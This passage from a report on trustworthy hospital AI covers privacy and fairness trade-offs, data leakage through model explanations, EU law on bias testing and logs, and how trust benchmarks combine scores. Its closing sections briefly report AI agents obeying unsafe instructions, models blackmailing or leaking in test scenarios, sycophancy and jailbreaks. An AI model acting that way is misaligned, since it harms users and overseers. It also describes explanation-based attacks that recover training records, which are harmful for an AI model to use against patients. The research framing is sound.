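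Group size only partly explains why some groups lose more accuracy than others under privacy protection. In an experiment with wildlife photographs, the private model did well on reptiles even though it had seen relatively few. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which even an over-represented group lost more accuracy than others because its gradients were larger. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simple networks, attributes the unequal loss to differences between the groups' features, clipping, and imbalance in the data.

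### How much better methods help

Zhao and colleagues address this by setting a minimum value for C. On the digits and a set of clothing pictures, this raised accuracy for the worst-recognised class by more than 10 percentage points compared with methods that let C shrink freely, and by 5 points compared with a fixed C.

Another remedy is to choose training settings for private training instead of copying those that suit an ordinary model. Demelius and colleagues tried this on six data sets at an ε of 5. Before the change, private training had widened the accuracy gap between groups in four of them. The new settings improved overall accuracy every time, but they removed the effect on the gap in only one of the four. Private training could also widen the accuracy gap while leaving other measures of fairness unchanged. Trying many settings on the same records also reduces privacy somewhat.

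The largest gains have come from pretraining, in which a model first learns from other data and then needs only small changes to fit the private records. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, started with a model trained on 14 million public photographs and adapted it privately to chest X-rays. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.892 at an ε of 8, against 0.900 without privacy protection. In a second set of X-rays, the accuracy gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were no larger overall than in models trained without that protection. Berrada and colleagues warn that this may hold only for groups above a certain size.

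A model's starting point matters more at stricter privacy settings. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models on five collections totalling 591,884 X-rays. The table compares ordinary training with private training at an ε of at most 1, averaged over the five collections. The worst-off group was usually patients aged 70 or over.

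| What the model learned from first | Fall in overall score | Fall for the worst-off group | Worst-off group's score with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, without privacy | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| X-rays, with privacy | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.697 |
| Labelled photographs | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.613 |
| Nothing | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.498 |

Pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs cut the worst-off group's loss by two-thirds. However, those 153,255 X-rays also came from patients, and the best result depended on using them without privacy protection. Pretraining privately on the same images kept only part of the gain. A narrow gap between groups proves little. The models with no pretraining (bottom row) had the smallest gap between age groups because they were close to guessing for everyone.

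Berrada and colleagues lost much less accuracy with photographs, even at an ε of 1. They used a larger photograph collection and a different model, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the loss depends on the method. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found that models usually remained clinically acceptable at an ε of around 10 but often lost substantial accuracy near 1. Only five of the studies examined fairness, so the medical evidence on it is still thin.

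### The part that no method can remove

Some loss of accuracy follows from the definition of differential privacy. If one patient can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, ten patients can change it by a factor of at most e<sup>10ε</sup>, which is about 2.7 when ε is 0.1.

Suppose the score missed either 20 or 30 of the 100 minority patients, and both are equally likely. Whatever the hospital publishes can be at most 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. Anyone who uses it to guess which case is true will therefore be wrong at least 1/(1 + 2.7) of the time, or 27 per cent. Replacing Laplace's mechanism with a better one couldn't bring the error rate below this limit. In the majority, the same difference of ten percentage points would involve 1,000 patients, and the factor would be e<sup>100</sup>, which is too large to hide the difference.

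The same limit applies to training. If ten patients in the records have a rare disease and ε is 0.1, their data can make the model at most 2.7 times as likely to learn to recognise it. At an ε of 1, the factor is about 22,000 and the limit hardly matters. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model failed on so many eights because of the way the program clipped gradients and added noise, and better methods can reduce that loss. The limit can't explain the failures, since the model had 500 examples of eights and an ε of 6.23.

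Strict differential privacy (with δ at zero) also makes exact equality between groups impossible. A private procedure that can produce a certain model from one set of records must have some chance of producing it from any other set, and no useful model has exactly equal error rates on every set. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, connects such impossibility results and describes a frontier of trade-offs between privacy, accuracy and fairness. In practice, a hospital needs only small gaps between groups, and more data can help with that. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites a proof that the difference in fairness between private and ordinary models shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, but for a rare disease there may be no more patients to add.

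### Testing for discrimination needs sensitive data

A hospital can't compare miss rates between ethnic groups unless it knows its patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, religion and health as special categories of data and restricts all three equally tightly. A vendor that wants to test for discrimination may therefore have no right to hold the data it needs. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could compare patients only by age and sex because their lists of X-rays didn't record race or ethnicity.

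Keeping demographic data away from a model doesn't stop it from discriminating. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites research in which X-ray models missed disease more often in female, young, Black and low-income patients. It also cites evidence that models can predict a patient's self-reported race from the image alone.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act of 2024 exceptionally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, were inadequate for the purpose. They also had to control access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias was corrected. A hospital that only used the system did not have this permission and would have needed another exception in data protection law, such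 as each patient's explicit consent.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, put the permission in a new Article 4a and extended it to more organisations. The permission already applies so that providers can start testing early, although most duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

| Who may use sensitive data to test for bias | Article 10(5), 2024 | Article 4a, 2026 |
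|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | No | Yes |
| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | No | Yes |

The regulation's recitals justify the change by noting that deployers can also cause bias and that systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate, such as a tool that scores applications for public permits and in effect shuts out certain groups. The argument about deployers applies to the hospital because its managers choose the threshold. A threshold that works for the vendor's test patients may miss more deteriorations in a minority that is common in this city but rare in the vendor's data.

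The case against the change is that every additional organisation holding such data can leak or misuse them. People who have been targeted for their religion or ethnicity have the most to fear from a new list, even one drawn up to protect them. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities, in a joint opinion on the European Commission's proposal in January 2026, wanted to keep the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final law requires strict necessity and keeps the safeguards of Article 10(5), but it covers far more organisations than before.

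Whether those safeguards work depends partly on how authorities apply Article 4a's condition about other data (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Synthetic records are one possible substitute for real data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites work in which privately generated records preserved overall accuracy but often made fairness worse for minorities. A hospital would have good reason to doubt a test based on such records, but it would need the real data to check whether they hide a bias.

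The extension seems justified for a hospital, which already holds medical records and can seriously harm patients if it never checks for bias. The argument is weaker for a company that would have to start collecting data on its customers' religion. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act leaves data protection law unaffected except through Articles 4a and 59, so the hospital must still tell patients how it uses their data.

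### The choice left to the hospital

The hospital can avoid part of the conflict by separating testing from publication. A few authorised employees could calculate the exact miss rates under Article 4a, and the hospital could add noise only to the figures it releases. Managers would then see the miss rates of 17 and 25 per cent and could investigate, even if the public saw a much less precise figure for the minority.

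Even if the vendor uses the best available starting point, tunes the clipping and adds records from more minority patients, a stricter ε may still mean more missed deteriorations in the minority. Someone then has to decide how many extra misses are acceptable for a given gain in privacy. Lowering ε better protects the past patients whose records trained the model, but makes the score less accurate for future patients, especially those unlike the majority.

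Minority patients have an interest in both accuracy and privacy. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* also cites evidence that they are more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that reveals whose records a model learned from. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) found that stronger privacy narrowed the differences in risk between groups. Relaxing privacy to make the score more accurate for minority patients could therefore expose their records most.

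The vendor's engineers can measure how each ε affects accuracy, but they shouldn't make the choice alone, because they bear neither risk. They should give the hospital each group's miss rate, and the gap between groups, at several values of ε and without privacy protection. The hospital's managers should then consult doctors, the data protection officer and patients, including some from the minority. After that, they should decide which version to use, if any, and publish their reasons. If they conclude that no version works well enough for minority patients, nurses should monitor those patients as closely as they would without the score.

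## When explanations and records conflict with privacy and secrecy

The hospital can add noise to the miss rates it publishes, but an explanation of a single alert is useful only if it is accurate. An accurate explanation reflects the model, which reflects the patient records the vendor used to train it, so the explanation can reveal information about those patients. Some methods return training records, because seeing similar past cases may help a doctor understand an alert. Others expose the current patient's measurements or how the vendor's model works.

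| Explanation of an alert | What someone could learn from it | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The past cases that influenced the score most | Whole records from the training data | Past patients |
| How much a tiny change in each input would change the score | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Past patients |
| How many points each measurement added | The measurements themselves | The current patient |
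| The smallest change that would have prevented the alert | Where the model draws the line | The vendor |

### What explanations reveal about patients

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) ran the first extensive tests in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They began with gradients, which show how much a tiny change in each input would change the output. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so tiny changes to those records barely affect the output and the gradients are small. An attacker who already has someone's record can request an explanation of the model's output for it and, if the gradients are small, guess that the record was in the training data.

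This attack did better than guessing on two of six data sets, one of shopping histories and one of hospital stays in Texas. The Texas model was right about 98 per cent of its training records but only 52 per cent of new ones, so it had memorised a great deal. The attack failed on census data and on records of diabetic patients, where the models did about as well on new records as on old ones. It also failed on two sets of photographs, because gradients vary too much from one image to the next. The explanations added nothing when the attacker already knew how wrong the model was about each record.

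Explanations that return past cases leaked far more. Shokri and colleagues tested a method that returns the training records whose removal would change a prediction most, and a patient's own record often strongly influences the prediction for that patient. They trained on the records of 2,000 diabetic patients and returned five records with each explanation. For 63 per cent of the patients, those five included their own record. The figure was 100 per cent for children under ten, though each training set included only about four of them.

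An attacker can also use this method to collect records they never had, by choosing each query to reveal a new one. Shokri and colleagues recovered 1,790 of 1,800 training examples from a set of dog and fish pictures, but only about 81 of the 2,000 diabetic patients' records. The attack can recover roughly as many records as the model has inputs, so a score with 97 inputs would expose about a hundred patients at most. That would still be a serious breach. Even a well-meaning doctor would see five other patients' records with every explanation.

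Shokri and colleagues suspected that explanations made by testing many altered inputs, such as those from the tool LIME, were safe from membership attacks, but later work has undermined that. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 attack studies, describe an attack that uses an explanation to choose which parts of an image to alter, then tracks how quickly the model's confidence falls. The attack scored between 0.915 and 0.931 with seven kinds of explanation, including LIME, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Part of that success came from the new procedure rather than the explanations, since a version without explanations also did better than older attacks. The review concludes that no type of explanation is always unsafe.

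An explanation can also reveal the current patient's data. Suppose a simple score adds 2 points for each breath per minute above a typical 16. If an explanation attributes 20 points to breathing, anyone who knows the formula can work out that the patient was taking 26 breaths a minute. Oksuz and colleagues cite one study that reconstructed inputs exactly from the Shapley values of linear models like this one, and another that partly recovered inputs from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. This hardly matters on the ward, where the doctor already has the measurements. But if the hospital removed the measurements from a report and sent the Shapley values to the vendor, it could still be sending health data.

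### What private explanations cost

If the vendor trains the model with differential privacy, any explanation that uses only the model has the same guarantee for the training patients. In *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, Manna and Sett (2024) trained three kinds of network with differential privacy (ε between 0.4 and 10) to recognise pneumonia and tuberculosis in chest X-rays. They compared each private model's explanations with those of an ordinary model of the same design, using only images on which the two agreed. Most of the private models were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones, but their explanations were very different. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means both explanations rank the pixels identically, the average similarity never exceeded 0.32.

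The private models' explanations may still be faithful to those models, since two models can reach the same diagnosis in different ways. But a hospital that has checked an ordinary model's explanations can't assume that the private version's are equally good. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites more direct evidence of harm, from a study that found explanations became much less faithful across many models and kinds of data.

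Private training does not protect the current patient, whose record was never in the training data. This probably explains a result in Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to infer people's sensitive attributes from the explanations those people received. Private training made the attack less successful in only 44 per cent of cases and lowered accuracy on all four data sets. Adding noise to the explanations worked much better, cutting the attack's success by up to 49 per cent while hardly changing most measures of faithfulness.

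Surprisingly, the noise hid a great deal without making the explanations measurably less faithful. Manna and Sett point out that researchers have no universally valid measure of faithfulness, so the measures may have missed a decline. Noise also means that a doctor who asks twice about the same alert gets two different answers. Someone who asks a hundred times could average the answers and remove most of the noise. The hospital can prevent both problems by generating each explanation once and storing it, but then it must protect another sensitive record.

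Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, report a much smaller trade-off. They adjusted the settings of some explanation methods for image models, and for others they capped extreme values, deleted weak ones and added noise. Across 15 methods, membership leakage fell by 46.5 to 95 per cent, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3 per cent. However, "utility" here means that an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly, so a useless explanation that never changed would get a perfect score. The researchers considered a measure closer to faithfulness but dropped it because its values were inconsistent between methods. Their approach also has no formal guarantee, so a better attack could undo some of the gain.

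### Trade secrets and security

Explanations can also help a competitor copy a model. For a linear model, a single gradient gives the weight of every input. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, a copy of a model that reads handwritten digits reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, while a copy made from answers alone needed 1,000 answers. In another, 1,000 counterfactuals were enough to make a copy that agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time. A bank customer who receives one counterfactual has far too few to do this, but a rival might collect enough by inventing a thousand customers. An attacker can then use the copy to practise attacks on patients' or customers' data.

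Security is harder to reconcile with openness. A fraudster who learns which change would have let a payment through can make that change next time. Loan applicants can use the same kind of explanation as intended, for example by paying off a debt, but they can also misuse it by hiding the debt.

The EU's Court of Justice had to deal with secrecy in case C-203/22, about the refused phone contract, because the credit agency argued that its logic was a trade secret. An Austrian court had found that the agency hadn't even given adequate reasons for being unable to explain the decision, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. The Court of Justice also ruled on national laws that exclude access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, as Lawyers Week's *Automated credit assessment* records. Instead, the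 court set out a procedure:

1. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court.
2. The authority or court weighs the person's rights against the company's interests in that particular case.
3. It then decides how much the person may see.

The company therefore no longer decides alone whether its secrets can be withheld, but the authority gets no formula for weighing them. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. In many cases that shouldn't require revealing any secret. For example, the bank can tell an applicant, without disclosing how its model works, that a debt of €8,000 would have led to approval. An authority that has the model can run it to check this, but the applicant can't and has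 to rely on a check they never see.

### One patient's alert history

Hospitals face a similar conflict over what to record. Suppose the patient who collapsed had been on the ward for four days, during which the software calculated 60 scores. A complete log would contain those scores, the 5,820 input values behind them, the threshold, the software version, and the times each nurse opened the screen. The family's lawyer would want all of it. But data minimisation is a reason to record less, and the GDPR's principle of storage limitation requires the hospital to keep personal data no longer than necessary.

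The AI Act's logging duty doesn't specify which inputs of a deterioration score to log. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the score counts as high-risk and the logging duties already apply, the patient's log would go through three stages.

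| Time since the hospital made the log | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to six months | The hospital must keep it | The legal duty justifies keeping it, but the hospital must still limit its contents and who can see it |
| After six months, while the hospital still needs it | The hospital must keep it if the system's purpose calls for a longer period | The hospital may keep what it needs for a specific purpose, such as a legal claim |
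| Once no purpose remains | No duty to keep it | The hospital must delete it or make it anonymous |

The two laws are formally compatible, but six months is short for the family. Under the EU's 2024 directive on defective products, they would have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. A hospital that deleted every log after six months could destroy the evidence against itself and justify this as privacy protection. Keeping every log for years, however, would mean storing detailed records on thousands of patients who never complain. A reasonable policy would be to delete routine logs early but preserve a patient's log after a collapse, a death or a complaint.

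The hospital might also try to save space by logging only the scores and looking up the inputs in the medical record when someone asks. That may not work, because staff may have corrected or backdated entries since the software produced the score. To show what data the software used at three in the morning, the hospital needs a copy of the inputs as they were then.

Logs are also personal data about staff. A manager investigating the collapse has a good reason to check when the nurse looked at the screen. Using the same log to rank nurses by response time would be harder to justify.

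### Showing different things to different people

A partial solution is to give different people different information. The patient's family could receive a plain account of the score, the threshold and what staff did. The doctor could see how much each measurement contributed to the score, but not other patients' records. An auditor could examine the full model and the complete logs on the vendor's premises, under a duty of confidentiality. Most people would then not see most of the confidential information, but they would have to trust that the auditor is competent and independent. This arrangement also doesn't stop an attacker who can obtain enough ordinary scores. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker builds explanations from the model's answers alone.

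Cryptography could reduce the need to show auditors everything. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a prototype for auditing AI this way. In their main example, a bank proves that a credit score came from its approved model:

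1. The bank commits to a digital fingerprint of the approved model, which would change if anyone altered the model.
2. It runs the model on a record from an approved set and generates a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced this score.
3. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model's internal numbers or the confidential data.

The researchers measured the computing requirements on a desktop computer. The ranges cover two proof programs for the first model and five sizes of the last model.

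| Model | Ordinary run | Generating a proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 110 parameters | 4.7 millionths of a second | 0.41–0.61 seconds | 0.16–0.33 seconds |
| Small neural network, 7,800 parameters | 6.7 millionths of a second | 0.74 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Image model, up to 3.5 million parameters | Not reported | 7.7–7.9 seconds | Not reported |

For the two small models, generating a proof took about 90,000 to 130,000 times as long as running the model. That is practical for one disputed score, the use Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend. For a constant stream of scores, they suggest proving only a sample, which leaves the rest with a weaker guarantee. The language model that drafts discharge letters would probably have billions of parameters, far more than any model in these tests.

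The most serious limit is that the proof applies to the model behind the fingerprint, which may not be the one in use. A dishonest bank could keep producing proofs for its approved model while using a different one to decide on loans. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. Closing this gap would require separate evidence of which software is running, such as a signed record of the model the bank has loaded.

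The prototype also did not test proofs of fairness or robustness, and a correct calculation can still give a wrong prediction. If a nurse entered the wrong heart rate, the hospital could still prove that the approved model produced a score of 90 from it. The calculation is also slightly approximate, because the proof covers a rounded version of the model. The rounding error can reach 0.1 per cent, enough to move a score from 93.95 to 94.04 and across the threshold.

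Such proofs could in principle make explanations more trustworthy too. The bank could prove that its approved model gives the applicant a score of 54 with their actual debt and 60 with a debt of €8,000. The applicant would then know that the counterfactual is true of that model, without the bank having to disclose how the model works.

### Conflicts that remain

Many of these conflicts disappear when each person receives only the information they need. The family can find out why there was no alert without seeing the vendor's model, and a manager can count missed deteriorations without seeing patients' names. Other conflicts remain even when only one person receives the information.

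The hospital, for example, has to decide which logs to delete before it knows what questions people will ask. If someone discovers a new kind of error five years later, investigators will need old logs that the hospital had no specific reason to keep, and data protection law doesn't let it store them just in case. Anonymous statistics can preserve some of the evidence, but they can't show what happened to a particular patient on a given night.

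The conflict is harder to resolve when the score is high because the model memorised an earlier patient with the same rare disease. A faithful explanation would have to reveal that patient's influence, and one that left it out would mislead the doctor. Shokri and colleagues similarly suggest that the explanations that resisted their attack may be bad ones if they give no sign that a model has memorised its training data. The vendor can reduce memorisation during training, but once the model relies on an earlier patient's record, no explanation can both fully inform the doctor and fully protect that patient's privacy.

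## Turning several findings into one verdict

An assessor who checks the hospital's software for validity, responsibility, privacy and explainability ends up with four findings, which may conflict. The managers can only buy the software or not, so someone has to combine the findings into one answer. The rule they use can affect the answer as much as the findings do.

Assessors commonly combine the four results into one verdict in one of three ways. They set a minimum for each requirement and reject any system that misses one, take an average of the scores weighted by importance, or judge each system by its lowest score, in line with NIST's remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. They can instead publish a profile, which shows all four results side by side, and give no verdict.

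### Two systems, two winners

Suppose two vendors offer the hospital rival products, and an assessor scores both from 0 to 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Responsibility | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Privacy | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Explainability | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Average, with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Lowest score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Minimum of 0.70 on each | Fails | Passes |

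A wins on the average because its strengths make up for its poor explanations, point for point. The other two rules allow no offsetting, so B wins under both.

Each rule except the lowest score also needs numbers that testing can't determine. Both systems would fail with a pass mark of 0.80 and pass with one of 0.40. A has the higher weighted average if explainability has a weight below about 36 per cent and the other three requirements share the rest equally. The hospital might be right to choose a low weight for explainability, because an alert only prompts a nurse to look at a patient. A bank that has to explain its refusals might also be right to choose a high weight and prefer B.

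The rule also affects what vendors improve. If buyers look at the average, A's vendor can improve whichever score is cheapest to raise. If buyers look at the lowest score, only better explanations will help A, and B's vendor gains nothing until it has improved all four scores. With pass marks, neither vendor has a reason to improve a score that already passes.

### Counting one weakness twice

Some lists, such as Kennedy-Mayo and Gord's nine shared characteristics, include both transparency and explainability. Suppose the assessor adds transparency as a fifth item but, having no separate evidence for it, reuses each system's explainability score. A's scores are now 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45, which average 0.73. B still averages 0.75, so it now leads even though neither system has changed. Explainability, A's weak point, now makes up 40 per cent of the average instead of 25 per cent.

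An exact duplicate doesn't affect the lowest score or the list of systems that pass. An assessor who wants an average can avoid counting evidence twice by checking which scores rest on the same evidence and giving that evidence a single weight. Partial overlap is harder to correct. The hospital's alert log is evidence for both validity and responsibility, and nobody can say exactly how much of each score it accounts for.

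### How good systems fail

Requiring a system to pass every test stops a vendor from hiding one serious fault behind three strengths, but it also rejects good systems more often than any single test would. Suppose each test wrongly fails a good system 5 per cent of the time, and the tests err independently. A good system then passes all four with probability 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.81, so it fails at least one about 19 per cent of the time. With seven tests, one for each item on the EU expert group's list or NIST's, that rises to 30 per cent. With fifteen, one for each characteristic in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it is 54 per cent.

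These figures are too high if the tests tend to err on the same systems. If the tests' errors are independent, each of the four tests can wrongly fail only about 1.3 per cent of good systems to keep the overall rate at 5 per cent. Without more test data, the assessor can achieve that only by lowering the pass marks, which lets more bad systems through. Allowing retakes also lets more bad systems through. A bad system with a 20 per cent chance of passing a test has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

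Measurement error affects the other two rules differently. Suppose B's true score is 0.75 on every requirement and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. Averaging the scores partly cancels the errors and halves the standard error. The lowest score is usually one that error has pushed down, so B's would be about 0.72 on average. The lowest-score rule therefore slightly understates balanced systems.

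### Can responsibility have a score?

The example assumes that A's 0.90 for responsibility is the same kind of number as its 0.95 for validity. A validity score can come from a measured error rate. A responsibility score might mean that the vendor and the hospital have assigned nine out of ten duties, and the unassigned one could be answering alerts at night. The responsibility score also depends on the hospital using the software, so the same version would score lower at a second hospital that has put nobody in charge of the threshold.

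Designers of tests for language models have mostly left out this requirement. *Position* (2024), which introduced the TrustLLM benchmark, sets out principles for eight dimensions of trustworthiness, but the benchmark measures only six, omitting transparency and accountability.

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to quantify all seven of the EU expert group's requirements, including accountability. They aim to make self-assessment less subjective. They treat the requirements and the parts of an AI system as a network, and apply PageRank, an algorithm that rates web pages by the links pointing to them. They also use a variant, TrustRank, in which people first choose some items they trust and the algorithm spreads that trust along the links. But people still make most of the judgements before the calculation, when they decide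 which parts depend on which requirements and which items to trust first. Papademas and colleagues accept that the second choice is subjective.

Some aspects of responsibility are measurable, such as the share of alerts that staff review or the time the vendor takes to answer a complaint. These figures belong in a profile and should not be averaged with accuracy, because an average could let a vendor's good organisation make up for a model that misses patients. For the basic duties, a condition works better than a score, because the hospital either has or hasn't met them, as with naming someone to set the threshold.

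### How language-model benchmarks combine their scores

*DecodingTrust* (2023) scores each language model separately on eight "perspectives", including toxicity, privacy and fairness. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) reports that a public leaderboard then sorted models by their average score. It reprints the scores of eight models, all from 2023 or earlier. The table applies three rules to the three models with the highest averages.

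| Rule | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with equal weights | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| Average, with 60 per cent of the weight on robustness | 69.7 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Lowest of the eight scores | 40.6 | 47.0 | 41.0 |

Each rule has a different winner, and all three models would fail if the pass mark were 50 on every perspective. Equal weights also give robustness extra influence, because three of the eight perspectives are kinds of robustness. Merging them into one would increase Llama 2's lead over GPT-4 from 5.5 points to 12.6.

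Steinle first considers removing only the models that another model beats on everything. That rule needs no weights, but it left seven of the eight models in DecodingTrust and 11 of the 21 in TrustLLM. Steinle therefore proposes drawing many random sets of weights and counting how often each model comes first. When no perspective was more important than another, Llama 2 won 56 per cent of the draws on DecodingTrust, and GPT-4 won 45 per cent on TrustLLM.

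This score has a clearer meaning than an average, and it shows how much the winner depends on the weights. But it gives a model no credit for coming second. Baidu's Ernie had the second-highest average on TrustLLM and won practically none of the draws. The score also depends on which other models are included, so adding a model similar to the leader can lower the leader's score.

TrustLLM's successor, TrustGen, went back to the plain average. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) rank CogView-3-Plus first among eight image generators with an average of 75.0, although it scored only 32.1 for truthfulness. If the models were ranked by their lowest scores, DALL-E 3 would come first and CogView-3-Plus fourth.

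Their table for language models has a more basic problem. For 16 of the 19 models, the fairness and privacy scores are identical to two decimal places. Separate tests would hardly ever produce that, so one column probably contains scores copied from the other. If so, the average counts one result twice. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the three models with different figures, leads the table by 0.07 points. Leaving out the privacy column, if that is the faulty one, drops o1-mini to sixth place, but leaving out the fairness column instead keeps it first.

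Composite scores remain common in 2026. *AgentAudit* (2026) gives AI agents a "Composite Trust Score" from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.1 and GPT-5 scored 80.6, while three other models scored between 22.6 and 57.6 for different reasons. Sarvam 105B most often obeyed unsafe instructions, Llama 3.3 70B often failed to finish the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly used its tools wrongly. A buyer could guard against an agent that fails to finish tasks, but an agent that obeys unsafe instructions poses a different kind of risk, and the composite score doesn't distinguish the two.

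An average can also hide a change within a single model. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports TrustLLM scores for a small language model before and after several kinds of compression. One kind lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, from 64.0 to 61.4, but the fairness score rose by almost 10 points while the scores for ethics, privacy and robustness each fell by 5 to 8.

Composite scores from different teams aren't comparable, because the teams don't measure the same qualities. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues read 68 papers on trust and language models for *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) and found 18 different definitions.

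### How far the scores follow general capability

A composite may also rise because models get better at everything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the weighted combination of those results on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

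| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly about social groups when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't contain the answer | −0.37 |
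| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to produce harmful output | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that is useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. This allows what they call "safetywashing", where developers present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

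A result can depend more on the choice of measure than on the quality being measured. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with language models' accuracy, while another had one of only 0.20.

A benchmark score that correlates highly with capability adds little to what a buyer already knows from a capability test. The benchmark may still be right, since capable models may really be better at recognising moral norms. But a composite that averages accuracy, ETHICS and TruthfulQA comes close to counting capability three times. Adding a benchmark with a negative correlation doesn't solve this, because a stronger model might gain on ETHICS and lose on biosecurity, and its average would stay the same while it became more dangerous in one respect.

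Later work supports the general finding but complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to score worse. The patterns held for models released before and after October 2024.

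Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ's accuracy score was closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other tests of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because of prejudice or poor reasoning, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them. Companies often report this score as their only bias result when they release a model.

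A benchmark's scoring method also had a large effect. Results from tests that use a language model as the judge resembled one another more than results from tests that measure the same quality. Averaging several such tests may therefore count the judge's tendencies more than once. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they accept harmless ones ranked models in nearly opposite orders. Averaging the two can therefore give a model that refuses everything the same middling score as one that makes a moderate number of both kinds of mistake.

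The size of such correlations depends on which models researchers include. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 40 models it was −0.16, though the uncertainty was too large to establish a real change. They also ran 18 models on three safety benchmarks for agents and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest at not completing harmful tasks and the worst at recognising harmless records. Its high safety ranking may partly reflect low capability, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

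These disagreements may explain why broad claims about trustworthiness and capability conflict. TrustLLM's website reports that models' trustworthiness rankings are often close to their general performance rankings, but *TrustLDM* (2026) cites a study of open models in which greater capability didn't necessarily bring greater trustworthiness. Whether more capable models score as more trustworthy depends partly on which dimensions a benchmark includes.

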